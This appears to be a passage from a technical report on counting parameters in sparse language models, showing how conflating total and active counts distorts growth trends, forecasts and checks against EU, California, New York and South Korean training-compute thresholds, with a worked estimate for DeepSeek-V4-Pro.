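The 5% growth fits best if Omdia used total parameters and included the sparse models of 2021. The hundredfold growth before that would also fit, since Switch-C has 143 times as many total parameters as T5, Google's 11-billion-parameter dense model of 2019, although it has fewer active parameters. But the hundredfold growth doesn't show that Omdia counted this way, because GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 (1.5 billion), and both are dense.

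Missing data could also make growth look slow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that reported parameter counts stayed near 1 trillion for three years while the leading American companies stopped reporting theirs. Training compute kept rising over the same period. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows by a factor of about five each year.

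Alexander Harrowell, an analyst at Omdia, links the slowdown largely to AI agents, which can use software tools for work that a larger model would otherwise do. That may help explain the slowdown in recent years, but it can't explain why growth slowed in 2021, well before agents were in wide use.

Omdia's average is consistent with Erdil's claim. If the largest models had about 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021, fell to 400 billion in 2024 and rose to 2 trillion by 2026, average growth would still be about 5% a year.

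### When the claim holds

Erdil dates the reversal to 2023, but his evidence starts later. He didn't estimate the size of GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, and he counts Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, among the larger models. The first model he estimated the size of was GPT-4o, from May 2024. The period of smaller models therefore lasted at least from May 2024 until Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 appeared in February 2025. OpenAI may have returned to smaller models with GPT-5.

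The claim also applies only to released models. Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, and the company never released a Claude 3.5 Opus. If OpenAI did distil GPT-4o, it had a larger model that it did not release. Erdil gave no estimate for any of Google's models.

The evidence that GPT-4o has fewer total parameters than GPT-4 is fairly strong. Price, speed and the knowledge test all support this conclusion, and Erdil's estimate would have to be nine times too low for the two models to be equal in size. The evidence for a tenfold decline is much weaker, and any reduction from about 2.5 to 18 times is plausible. Active parameters probably declined too, though this is unproven, and training compute may have risen or fallen.

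Testing GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the same obscure facts would be a better check than estimating each model's size from its score. Under Li's original fit, a model with one-ninth as many total parameters should score about 14 percentage points lower.

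## Using parameter counts in trend data and forecasts

The main public datasets list sparse models by total parameter count alongside dense models, which can badly distort growth rates. The largest total count grew ninefold in under eight months from GPT-3 to Google's Switch Transformer, a rate of about 34-fold a year, while the largest dense model grew only about 1.8-fold a year from GPT-3 to PaLM. Anyone fitting a trend should separate total from active counts, and for many questions training compute is a better measure than either.

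### How the main datasets record sparse models

Many published charts of model size use data from Epoch AI's model database. According to its documentation, the database has a single "Parameters" field, defined as the number of learnable parameters in the model and filled in for 2,377 of 3,731 models. The documentation lists no field for active parameters. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table whose fields and figures match Epoch's, lists DeepSeek-V3 at 671 billion parameters and mentions the 37 billion active ones only in a notes column. It does the same for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large (389 billion total, 52 billion active).

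Epoch AI estimates compute for sparse models from the active experts, so the size and compute figures in the same row of its data can be based on different parameter counts.

Searching the notes in *Compute-intensive models* for "Mixture-of-Experts" is not a reliable way to find sparse models. The search misses DeepSeek-R1, whose note is only "671B total 37B activated", and wrongly picks up ByteDance's Doubao-pro, which does *not* use that design according to its note. DataHub, a data-sharing site, hosts a March 2026 copy of Epoch's data in four files, but only the file of frontier models has a "Sparsity" column. DataHub also lists about 21,600 rows for the file of all models, nearly six times Epoch's own count. It probably counted lines of text, which inflates the total because many notes contain line breaks.

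When a developer doesn't disclose a model's size, the parameter field is often blank, as it is for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Compute-intensive models*. But some of the table's figures come from leaks. It lists Google's PaLM 2 at 340 billion parameters, based on documents leaked to CNBC. Its estimate of the amount of text used to train GPT-4 is based on the SemiAnalysis leak, though it leaves that model's size blank.

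Models with blank sizes are then missing from charts. Epoch AI's *AI Models* page plots only models with an estimate for the chosen measure, and marks speculative estimates with a question mark. For recent years, a chart of parameters therefore shows mostly open models, which can make growth look slower than it was.

Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data and defines its measure as the total number of learnable weights. Its explanation of parameters doesn't mention sparse models. A newer version, *Notable AI models*, can colour models by whether the developer reported their training compute or Epoch estimated it, but doesn't describe a similar label for parameters. Past editions of Stanford's AI Index took their parameter charts from Epoch's data, so those charts have the same limits.

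Some smaller datasets list total and active parameters separately. Thompson's *Models Table* has a column for dense or mixture-of-experts designs, and its paid version shows both counts. The *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026) also has both and marks missing figures "undisclosed", but it calculates training tokens per parameter from the total. Databricks' DBRX, with 12 trillion training tokens, 132 billion total parameters and 36 billion active, therefore has a listed ratio of 91 tokens per parameter. Using the active count gives 333, which is the figure to compare with a dense model's ratio.

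### Epoch AI's 2022 study and the parameter gap

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) studied 238 notable models in the Epoch AI paper *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*. They found that model sizes grew by roughly 25% a year until 2018 and about eightfold a year from 2018 to 2022. They also found very few models between 20 and 70 billion parameters, which they called the parameter gap. Below the gap, model sizes grew about threefold a year, while the 27 models above it showed no clear trend.

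The study included sparse models in these trends at their total size. In a footnote, Villalobos and colleagues warned that two early sparse models from Google, GShard and Switch Transformer, might distort the trend for large language models. The large models seemed to shrink over time when these two were included, but the trend was flat without them. The study left sparse models out of its comparison of size with training compute, because they scale differently from dense ones.

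The dataset included only the largest model from each paper, which may have made the distortion worse. For the Switch Transformer paper, that rule selects Switch-C over Switch-XXL, which has fewer parameters but does more arithmetic per token.

Villalobos and colleagues thought the gap had two main causes. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model, so competing models had to be large too, and training a model with more than about 20 billion parameters required splitting it across several servers. They expected the gap to close within a couple of years, and Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen models are among those that have since filled it. Whether a sparse model falls in the gap depends on whether total or active parameters are counted. Mixtral 8x7B is in the gap by total parameters (46.7 billion) but below it by active parameters (12.9 billion), while DeepSeek-V3 is above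 it by total parameters and in it by active ones.

### How one sparse model changes the growth rate

The formula for annual growth between two models is

growth per year = (later size / earlier size)^(1 / years between them)

OpenAI published GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Google published Switch Transformer in January 2021, and BigDATAwire's *Google’s New Switch Transformer Model Achieves 1.6 Trillion Parameters, Efficiency Gains* (2021) described it as nearly ten times GPT-3's size. PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, followed in April 2022. The table extends three growth rates from these models to July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

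| Series | Growth per year | Prediction for July 2026 | Largest known figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total, GPT-3 to Switch-C | 34 times | 4 × 10²⁰ parameters | 2.8 trillion published (Kimi K3) |
| Largest dense model, GPT-3 to PaLM | 1.8 times | 7 trillion parameters | 540 billion (still PaLM, among the models in this report's tables) |
| Training compute, GPT-3 to PaLM | 3 times | 3e26 FLOP | 4.6e26 FLOP, estimated (Grok 3, February 2025) |

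The first prediction is more than 100 million times K3's total. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a model that size would fill the memory of about 10 million NVIDIA GB300 racks.

The dense trend does far better but still predicts a model with 7 trillion parameters, 13 times as many as PaLM. Developers instead moved to sparse designs and trained on more text. The largest closed models are rumoured to have totals close to 7 trillion, but they are probably sparse, so the similarity doesn't confirm the trend.

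The compute trend comes closest, but it was too low for Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used about seven times as much compute as the trend gives for February 2025. Switch Transformer is not in this series because it used at most about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute. Fedus and colleagues described the design as having "an outrageous number of parameters" but requiring a constant amount of computation.

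A sparse outlier can also make growth look too slow. If the series starts with Switch-C instead of ending with it, the largest published total grew only 1.8-fold in the five and a half years to Kimi K3, or 11% a year rather than 34-fold a year.

A badly chosen starting point can distort a trend even when sparse models are removed. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are both dense, and the parameter count rose from 1.5 billion to 175 billion between them in about 15 months, which is growth of roughly 41 times a year. A fit to many models is safer than a line through two, whether it uses total or active parameters.

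### The 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4

In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, citing conversations with OpenAI. The figure spread widely, often in a picture of a tiny GPT-3 next to an enormous GPT-4. Sam Altman dismissed it in an interview in January 2023. By April, *Size Doesn't Matter* (Romero, 2023) was reporting a rumour of 1 trillion. Feldman's figure was about 56 times the 1.8 trillion that later leaked.

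A compute estimate would have raised doubts at the time. Training a dense model of 100 trillion parameters on only as much text as GPT-3 used would take 1.8e26 FLOP, about eight times the figure in the GPT-4 leak. Training it at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2e30 FLOP and 2,000 trillion tokens, about 60 times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on.

A total of 100 trillion parameters was less absurd for a sparse model. At Switch-C's sparsity, only about 100 billion of them would be active. Such a model might have done less arithmetic per token than GPT-3, so the picture of the two circles would have been misleading even if the total was right.

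The press had also made very large total parameter counts seem normal. *Trillions of Parameters*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, described Switch Transformer and Wu Dao 2.0 as part of the same "trend toward ever-larger models". Such coverage may have made the rumour easier to believe, but the main error was trusting a secondhand claim about an unfinished model.

### Brain comparisons and timelines

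The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, though some estimates are up to ten times higher. People have often treated this number as a target for AI models. BaGuaLu's developers compared parameters to synapses in 2022. People's Daily's *参数规模达2.8万亿，全球最大规模开源模型发布* (2026) quoted a Moonshot representative who likened Kimi K3's parameters to the brain's neural connections and said that having nearly 3 trillion of them let the model know more, think more deeply and answer more accurately. The article didn't give the model's active parameter count.

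K3's total parameter count is about 3% of 100 trillion, and its active count is about 0.1%. The choice of count changes the comparison 27-fold, but comparing parameters with synapses at all is a larger problem. A synapse is a living cell structure that changes over time, and nobody has shown that it is functionally equivalent to one parameter. The first of the representative's three claims has the best support, since total parameters help a model store facts.

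Using the synapse count as a finish line gives almost any date:

| Trend | When the largest model reaches 100 trillion parameters |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 to Switch-C, 34 times a year | March 2022 |
| GPT-3 to PaLM, 1.8 times a year | Around the end of 2030 |
| Switch-C to Kimi K3, 11% a year | About 2061 |

Going by software capacity alone, the date had already passed by November 2021, when Persia's developers tested a 100-trillion-parameter recommender system that had no general intelligence.

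The difference between total and active parameters also affects more careful forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", written for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives its timelines in terms of training compute but uses a parameter count to estimate how much training data a transformative model would need. In a sparse model, the total parameter count doesn't determine the arithmetic per token as it does in a dense model, so a forecaster who updates the method has to decide whether to use total or active parameters in the data estimate. This ambiguity doesn't show that Cotra's dates were wrong.

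It can also be unclear whether a forecast came true. In *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined that the largest models of 2023 would have about half a trillion parameters. If the GPT-4 leak is right, his figure was too low by a factor of 3.6 for total parameters and too high by a factor of 1.8 for active ones.

| Claim | Error from sparsity | Error from other causes |
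|---|---|---|
| Size grows 34 times a year | Most of it | A line through only two models |
| GPT-4 will have 100 trillion parameters | Little | Secondhand source, no check on compute |
| Kimi K3 is approaching the brain | A factor of 27 between its two counts | Parameters and synapses aren't equivalent |
| Model sizes stopped growing near 1 trillion | Some, from the sparse records of 2021 | Closed models missing from the data |

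### Cleaning a dataset

1. **Keep one row for each pretraining run.** In *Compute-intensive models*, the compute of Qwen2-72B appears in four rows, because NVIDIA built three other models on it. Epoch's "Base model" field helps to find such cases, though it has an entry for only 19% of models.
2. **Make separate columns for total and active parameters.** For a dense model, enter the same number in both. If a sparse model's active count is unknown, leave it blank instead of assuming a sparsity factor. Put large lookup tables in a third column. Villalobos and colleagues had a similar reason for treating a 2014 version of Word2Vec as an outlier, since its roughly 10 billion parameters were word embeddings.
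3. **Add training compute and the method behind it.** For V3, *Compute-intensive models* uses a hardware estimate of 4.56e24 FLOP, though its notes also give 3.3e24 from 6ND. For Hunyuan-Large it uses Tencent's own formula, which gives 3.5e24 FLOP, while 6ND gives 2.2e24. It's best to recalculate every model in the same way where possible.
4. **Mark each figure as disclosed, leaked or estimated.** A single label for the whole row isn't enough. Epoch AI called its compute estimate for Doubao-pro "high-precision" because it came from parameters and tokens, but *Compute-intensive models* marks both of those inputs as speculative.
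5. **Record a range.** Use a specific one if it exists, such as 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4, and otherwise Epoch's general ranges of 3, 10 or 31 times either way.
6. **Leave out figures that already assume a trend.** The compute entry for Grok-1.5 is the geometric mean of the estimates for Grok-1 and Grok-2, so it adds no evidence about growth between them. Thompson's token estimates start from a parameter count and an assumed ratio, which makes them unsuitable for testing how that ratio has changed.
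7. **Count a model only if its developer finished the main training run.** Put capacity tests, partly trained models and announced plans in a separate list. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 1e25 FLOP included Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth while it was still in training, with a note that the estimate was preliminary. Such an entry needs a later check.

The range in step 5 matters most over short periods. If one endpoint could be off by a factor of 3, the annual growth factor could be off by a factor of 3^(1/years). That factor is 1.25 over five years, 1.7 over two and nearly 6 over the seven and a half months from GPT-3 to Switch Transformer.

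Here are some entries after cleaning:

| Model | Total | Active | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Use in a trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 3.2e23 | Disclosed sizes and tokens | Yes |
| Switch-C | 1.57 trillion | About 1.5 billion | Under 5e21 to 8.2e22 | Disclosed total; other figures estimated | Yes, but not in a dense series |
| BaGuaLu | 174 trillion | Not comparable | None | Largest size the system could train | No |
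| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 | Leaked sizes, estimated compute | Yes, with and without it |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3.3e24 to 4.6e24 | Disclosed sizes; compute by two methods | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Unknown | Disclosed sizes | In size series only |

### When to use compute instead

Training compute is a better series than parameter counts for tracking how fast developers are scaling up when the data include both dense and sparse models. It measures the computation used to train each model, so it can be compared across models that use different shares of their parameters for each token.

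In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues considered parameter counts easier to establish than compute, because a published architecture usually gives them. For leading closed models, compute is now easier to establish, because outsiders can often estimate the chips and training time even when the size is secret. *Compute-intensive models*, whose newest entries date from early 2025, gives no parameter count for eight of the ten models with the most training compute. The other two are Llama 3.1 405B and Doubao-pro, and Doubao-pro's count is speculative.

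Only 38% of models in Epoch AI's whole database have a compute figure, while 64% have a parameter count. Switching from parameters to compute therefore loses many smaller models, and several of the remaining compute figures are estimated from benchmark scores.

Forecasts don't have to use parameter counts. Epoch AI projected the number of future large models from six inputs, including spending on the largest training run, computing power per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6 times a year until 2030, and about 30 notable models exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with about 10 in the conservative scenario and about 80 in the aggressive one. This range is wide, but outsiders can check inputs such as spending and chip performance more easily than a secret parameter count.

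Parameter counts remain the right choice for forecasting hardware needs. Forecasting memory requires trends in total parameters and bits per parameter, while forecasting arithmetic per token requires the trend in active parameters.

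## Checking a sparse model against legal thresholds

The main AI laws set their size thresholds in training compute, so the calculation for a sparse model should use active parameters. The EU's threshold is 1e25 FLOP, and California, New York and South Korea use 1e26. A few provisions mention a number of parameters instead, but none specifies whether that number is the total or active count.

The 6ND formula puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute 3% below the EU threshold, but the computation that the formula leaves out probably takes it just over. Using total instead of active parameters would wrongly put the model above all four thresholds.

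### What each rule counts

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | Meaning of "parameters" | Training that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | In force | Over 1e25 FLOP | Not part of the test | Pretraining, fine-tuning and making private synthetic data |
| EU, general-purpose model | In force | About a billion parameters in a recital; over 1e23 FLOP in the guidelines | Undefined | Compute that directly updates the parameters |
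| EU, designation by the Commission | In force | None; number of parameters is one criterion | Undefined | Training compute is another criterion |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Over 1e26 operations | Not part of the test | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Over 1e26 operations | Not part of the test | Modelled on California |
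| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force | 1e26 FLOP, plus other conditions | Not part of the test | Cumulative training compute |
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Tens of billions of parameters in a definition; over 1e26 operations for reporting | Undefined | Not specified |
| US export rule of 2025 | Rescinded May 2025 | 1e26 operations | Not part of the test | Pretraining and later training |

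**European Union.** *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds the threshold. The model's provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack.

The billion-parameter threshold comes from recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which treats models of at least that size, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. In practice, companies use the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which replace the parameter count with another indicator that a model is general-purpose: it was trained using more than 1e23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on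 them.

The two tests can disagree even for dense models. Among the Commission's anonymous examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters used 7.5e22 FLOP, while one with 600 million used 1.3e23. The indicator isn't conclusive, because a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its developer trained it with 1e24 FLOP.

The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when its compute is below 1e25 FLOP. The first criterion in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act is "the number of parameters of the model", which for DeepSeek-V4-Flash could mean 284 billion total parameters or 13 billion active ones. The annex also lists the data, compute and types of input and output, and the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. With so many criteria, the Commission doesn't need to settle on one parameter count, but a provider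 should give it both.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 "integer or floating-point operations". The law defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts, but it sets no minimum number of weights. It also gives no formula for estimating compute and no margin of error.

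**New York.** The legislature first passed a broader definition. The National Law Review reported that a frontier model had to exceed both 1e26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, or be distilled from such a model at a cost of over $5 million. An amendment removed the cost test and the distillation clause and brought the definition close to California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert, reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write detailed rules. Those rules could specify how to count compute.

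South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It places safety duties on systems above a threshold of cumulative training compute, which a government decree sets at 1e26 FLOP. Under the decree, the duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as having, among other things, "at least tens of billions of parameters", but did not say whether to count total or active parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released after the order was revoked, would have met that condition only if all 117 billion of its parameters were counted, rather than the 5.1 billion active ones. The ambiguity had little practical effect, because the order's interim reporting duty depended on compute. A US export rule of January 2025 would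 have required licences to export the weights of some closed models, but the Commerce Department announced in May that it was rescinding the rule, days before companies had to comply.

### The Commission's methods of calculation

The Commission's guidelines allow either the hardware method described earlier or a count of the operations in training. For "some dense" language models, they shorten the count to

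C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is "the total number of model parameters" and D is the number of training tokens. The guidelines give no equivalent formula for sparse models, for which P has to be the active count.

The formula also leaves out attention between tokens, and the guidelines' test for when this is safe appears to contain a mistake. A footnote allows the formula if the number of *parameters* is much larger than a twelfth of the context length in tokens, but the paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the guidelines cite uses the model's *width* instead. Almost any language model would pass the footnote's test. At V4-Pro's full context length of a million tokens, a twelfth is about 83,000, so the model passes the footnote's test with 49 billion active parameters but fails the original test with a width of 7,168.

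For the 1e25 threshold, the European Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give these examples:

| Include | Leave out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Every repeat of the same data | Repeated calculation of intermediate results to save memory |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later discarded | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
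| Training of any earlier weights built into the model | Training of a parent model used for distillation |
| | Training of reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

All operations count equally, whatever their precision, so a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one. The estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement, and the provider must document its assumptions.

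The Commission's hardware examples assume 50% utilisation, which is high for a sparse model. Applying that assumption to DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours gives 5.0e24 FLOP, about a quarter more than the earlier full estimate of 4.0e24.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the 1e25 line

V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so 6ND reaches 1e25 FLOP at

1e25 / (6 × 49 billion) = 34.0 trillion tokens

*DeepSeek-V4* gives 33 trillion for the main training run, and therefore 9.70e24 FLOP. The remaining gap is 3.0e23 FLOP.

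Rounding alone can't close the gap. With 49.5 billion active parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens, the highest values that round to the published ones, the estimate is 9.95e24. The active count also seems right. The published dimensions give about 28.2 billion parameters in the experts that each token uses, 19.3 billion in attention, 0.9 billion in the output head and 0.2 billion in the routers. These add up to 48.6 billion.

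DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with one extra module that predicts a further token. Calculated from the same dimensions, and counting its use of the output head, the module has about 1.8 billion active parameters. Over 33 trillion tokens it adds 3.6e23 FLOP, slightly more than the gap. This compute should count, because training the module also adjusts the main model's parameters. DeepSeek could argue that the module is auxiliary, but the guidelines' examples of auxiliary models are separate models, such as reward models.

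**Attention.** V4-Pro compresses earlier text before attending to it. About half of its 61 layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry, and the rest merge every 128. All of them also look at the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. Each layer has 128 heads, and each head does 512 multiplications to compare a token with an entry and another 512 to use the result. Training therefore takes

3 × 2 × 128 × (512 + 512) = 786,432 FLOP

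for each entry in each layer.

Training began with sequences of about 4,000 tokens. If a single document fills the sequence, a token has about 2,000 tokens before it on average:

- 30 layers with light compression: 512 + 128 = 640 entries each
- 31 layers with heavy compression: 16 + 128 = 144 entries each
- All layers: 23,664 entries, or 18.6 billion FLOP per token

That is 6% of the 294 billion FLOP per token that 6N gives. Over the whole run it adds up to 6.1e23 FLOP, about twice the gap.

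Actual documents are often shorter, and DeepSeek prevented tokens from attending to other documents packed into the same sequence. If tokens attended only to the latest 128 tokens, attention would add 2.0e23 FLOP. Attention alone would close the gap if the average token had about 475 earlier tokens in its document.

| Part | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 9.70e24 | 9.70e24 |
| Prediction module | 0.36e24 | 1.01e25 |
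| Attention, from short documents to full sequences | 0.20e24 to 0.61e24 | 1.03e25 to 1.07e25 |
| Longer sequences later in training | Unknown | Higher |
| Post-training | Unknown | Higher |

DeepSeek later lengthened the sequences to 16,000, 64,000 and a million tokens. At 64,000 tokens, attention would add about 12% to 6N for full-length documents. The report doesn't state how many tokens DeepSeek used at each length.

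V4-Pro's training compute was therefore probably just above 1e25 FLOP before post-training began. If all the training documents were short and we use the lowest values that round to the published figures (48.5 billion parameters and 32.5 trillion tokens), the sum is almost exactly 1.0e25.

If only 6ND counted for the main run, post-training could determine whether the model reaches the threshold. Reinforcement learning at 8 FLOP per active parameter per token would make up the shortfall after about 760 billion tokens. DeepSeek hasn't published how much it used.

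It's also unclear how much of this work the EU would count, because the final model learned by imitating more than ten specialist models. The guidelines exclude the training of parent models used in distillation, even when the parent is the same model. But they also treat everything a provider does after the large pretraining run as part of developing one model. The exclusion is the more specific rule, so the specialists' training probably doesn't count, while the final model's own training does.

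**The error from using total parameters.** The mistaken figure of 3.2e26 FLOP for V4-Pro would also exceed the 1e26 thresholds, although the model's actual compute is about a tenth of 1e26. The same mistake would put V4-Flash above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Its 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens give 2.5e24 FLOP, well below the threshold, but its total parameter count would give 5.5e25.

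### Modified, merged and distilled models

A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. The EU guidelines treat it as an indicator of this if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 1e25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 1e23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

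Suppose a company fine-tunes V4-Pro on 500 billion tokens. Calculated with active parameters, the fine-tuning takes 1.5e23 FLOP, about 1.5% of the original compute. If the company used total parameters for the fine-tuning, it would get 4.8e24 FLOP, about half of the original compute, and wrongly conclude that it had become a provider. It would need to fine-tune on more than 11 trillion tokens to reach a third of the original compute.

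The EU adds the compute from the original developer's further training to the same model's total, so a model that starts below 1e25 FLOP can cross the threshold through later updates.

California also counts the compute used for later changes, but its wording is harder to apply when one company modifies another's model. The AGORA text counts the original training run together with any material modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A lightly fine-tuned copy of a frontier model could therefore be a frontier model itself. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so a company that only did the fine-tuning probably isn't one.

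Under the EU guidelines, a merged model's compute is the sum of the compute used to produce the combined weights. Merging two separately trained models of 6e24 FLOP each would give a total of 1.2e25 FLOP. If both came from the same base model, it would make sense to count the base model's compute only once, but the guidelines don't address this case. The rule also covers a sparse model that starts from a dense model's weights, so its developer has to include the compute used to train the dense model.

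The EU rules treat distillation more leniently. Suppose a parent model with 100 billion active parameters took 1e26 FLOP to train. It generates 10 trillion tokens of private training text for a student model, and the developer discards half. Generating the text, including the discarded half, takes 2 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 2e24 FLOP. This counts towards the student's total, but the parent's 1e26 does not. If the student's own training takes 5e24, its total is 7e24, below the EU threshold. California's law has no clause on distillation, and New York dropped its clause.

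### Who does the calculation, and when

In the EU, the legal duties apply to the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Uploading a model for download or offering it through an API counts as placing it on the market. A provider outside the EU has the same duties.

1. Before the large pretraining run, the provider estimates the model's cumulative compute from its planned size and data.
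2. If the estimate is above 1e25 FLOP, it notifies the Commission within two weeks. The notice gives the compute to two significant figures and explains the method.
3. If the estimate is lower, the provider keeps track of actual and expected compute during training and afterwards.
4. If it later becomes clear that the model will cross the threshold, the same two-week limit applies.

By the 6ND estimate, a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would cross the threshold at 16 trillion training tokens. If a planned model's estimate comes within about 20% of the threshold, it would be sensible to add the compute for attention and post-training.

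The 30% tolerance complicates such cases. An estimate of 9.7e24 FLOP for V4-Pro would be within the tolerance if the true figure were 1.07e25, yet the two are on opposite sides of the threshold. The guidelines don't resolve this directly, but they call for a notice when a model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, which favours notifying.

A provider can argue in its notice that the model doesn't have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must prove this, and the Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. DeepSeek could cite its own estimate that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning. Its duties would continue while the Commission decided.

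The EU's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

California's definition covers a developer that has started training and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold, so a company can't wait for the final total to check whether it is covered. The strictest duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. New York's amended law uses the same revenue test.

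### What a regulator can check

An open-weight model's files show its active parameter count but not how many tokens the developer trained it on. The figure of 33 trillion training tokens for V4-Pro is DeepSeek's own, and the company's separate *DeepSeek-V4* model card gives the total and active sizes but not the number of training tokens or the compute.

The AI Act requires providers to document the training process and the compute used, and to give this information to the Commission on request. It exempts free and open-source models from that duty unless they have systemic risk. DeepSeek released V4-Pro under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence, so whether it must keep these documents for the Commission may depend on whether the model crossed the threshold. The Commission also has separate powers to request information and evaluate models, which can help in such a case.

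A regulator with records of the chips could compare the two methods. At 35% utilisation of an H100's 16-bit peak, 1.05e25 FLOP would take about 8.4 million GPU-hours and the erroneous 3.2e26 would take about 250 million, so the regulator could easily detect a mix-up between total and active parameters. The records would be much less useful for deciding whether V4-Pro used 9.7e24 or 1.07e25 FLOP, because changing the assumed utilisation from 35% to 39% would account for the whole difference. To decide that, the regulator would need the developer's training logs, with the number of tokens at each sequence length.

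California's public transparency reports are less useful because they don't have to include parameters, tokens or compute. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training begins that a model will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify that it is.

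## Whether compute thresholds catch the most capable models

California and New York set their thresholds at 1e26 FLOP to single out the most advanced AI models, but some of those models fall below that level. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 1e26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 1e25 would probably catch them today, but it would also cover some much smaller developers, and the states would have to keep lowering it as training methods improve.

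### What Anthropic disclosed

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models and that many of them took far less than 1e26 FLOP. Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer, suggested in a blog post that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 1e26 FLOP, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research.

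The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, as backslashN noted on LessWrong, citing a later clarification on X. But Anthropic didn't give figures for individual models, explain how it calculated the overall figure, or publish total or active parameter counts.

The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 1e26 operations. The threshold may therefore catch Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, but miss other models that advanced the frontier.

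How compute is counted could matter for a model near the threshold. The EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training text, but Anthropic may have left it out. If a parent model with 600 billion active parameters generated 10 trillion tokens, that would add 1.2e25 FLOP.

Without parameter and token counts, outsiders can't redo the calculation. Anthropic is the only source for the claim, which supports a change in the law that the company was already seeking. But Anthropic knows its own training runs, and the claim is plausible, because sparse models need a great deal of text to reach 1e26 operations. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would need 160 trillion tokens to reach that level, nearly five times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. A dense model with K3's 2.8 trillion total parameters would need only 6 trillion.

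### The dispute over 1e25

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 1e25 FLOP for large developers. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this is about a hundredth of the compute of the leading models, which he put at roughly 1e27 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he expected the threshold to also cover developers of less capable systems.

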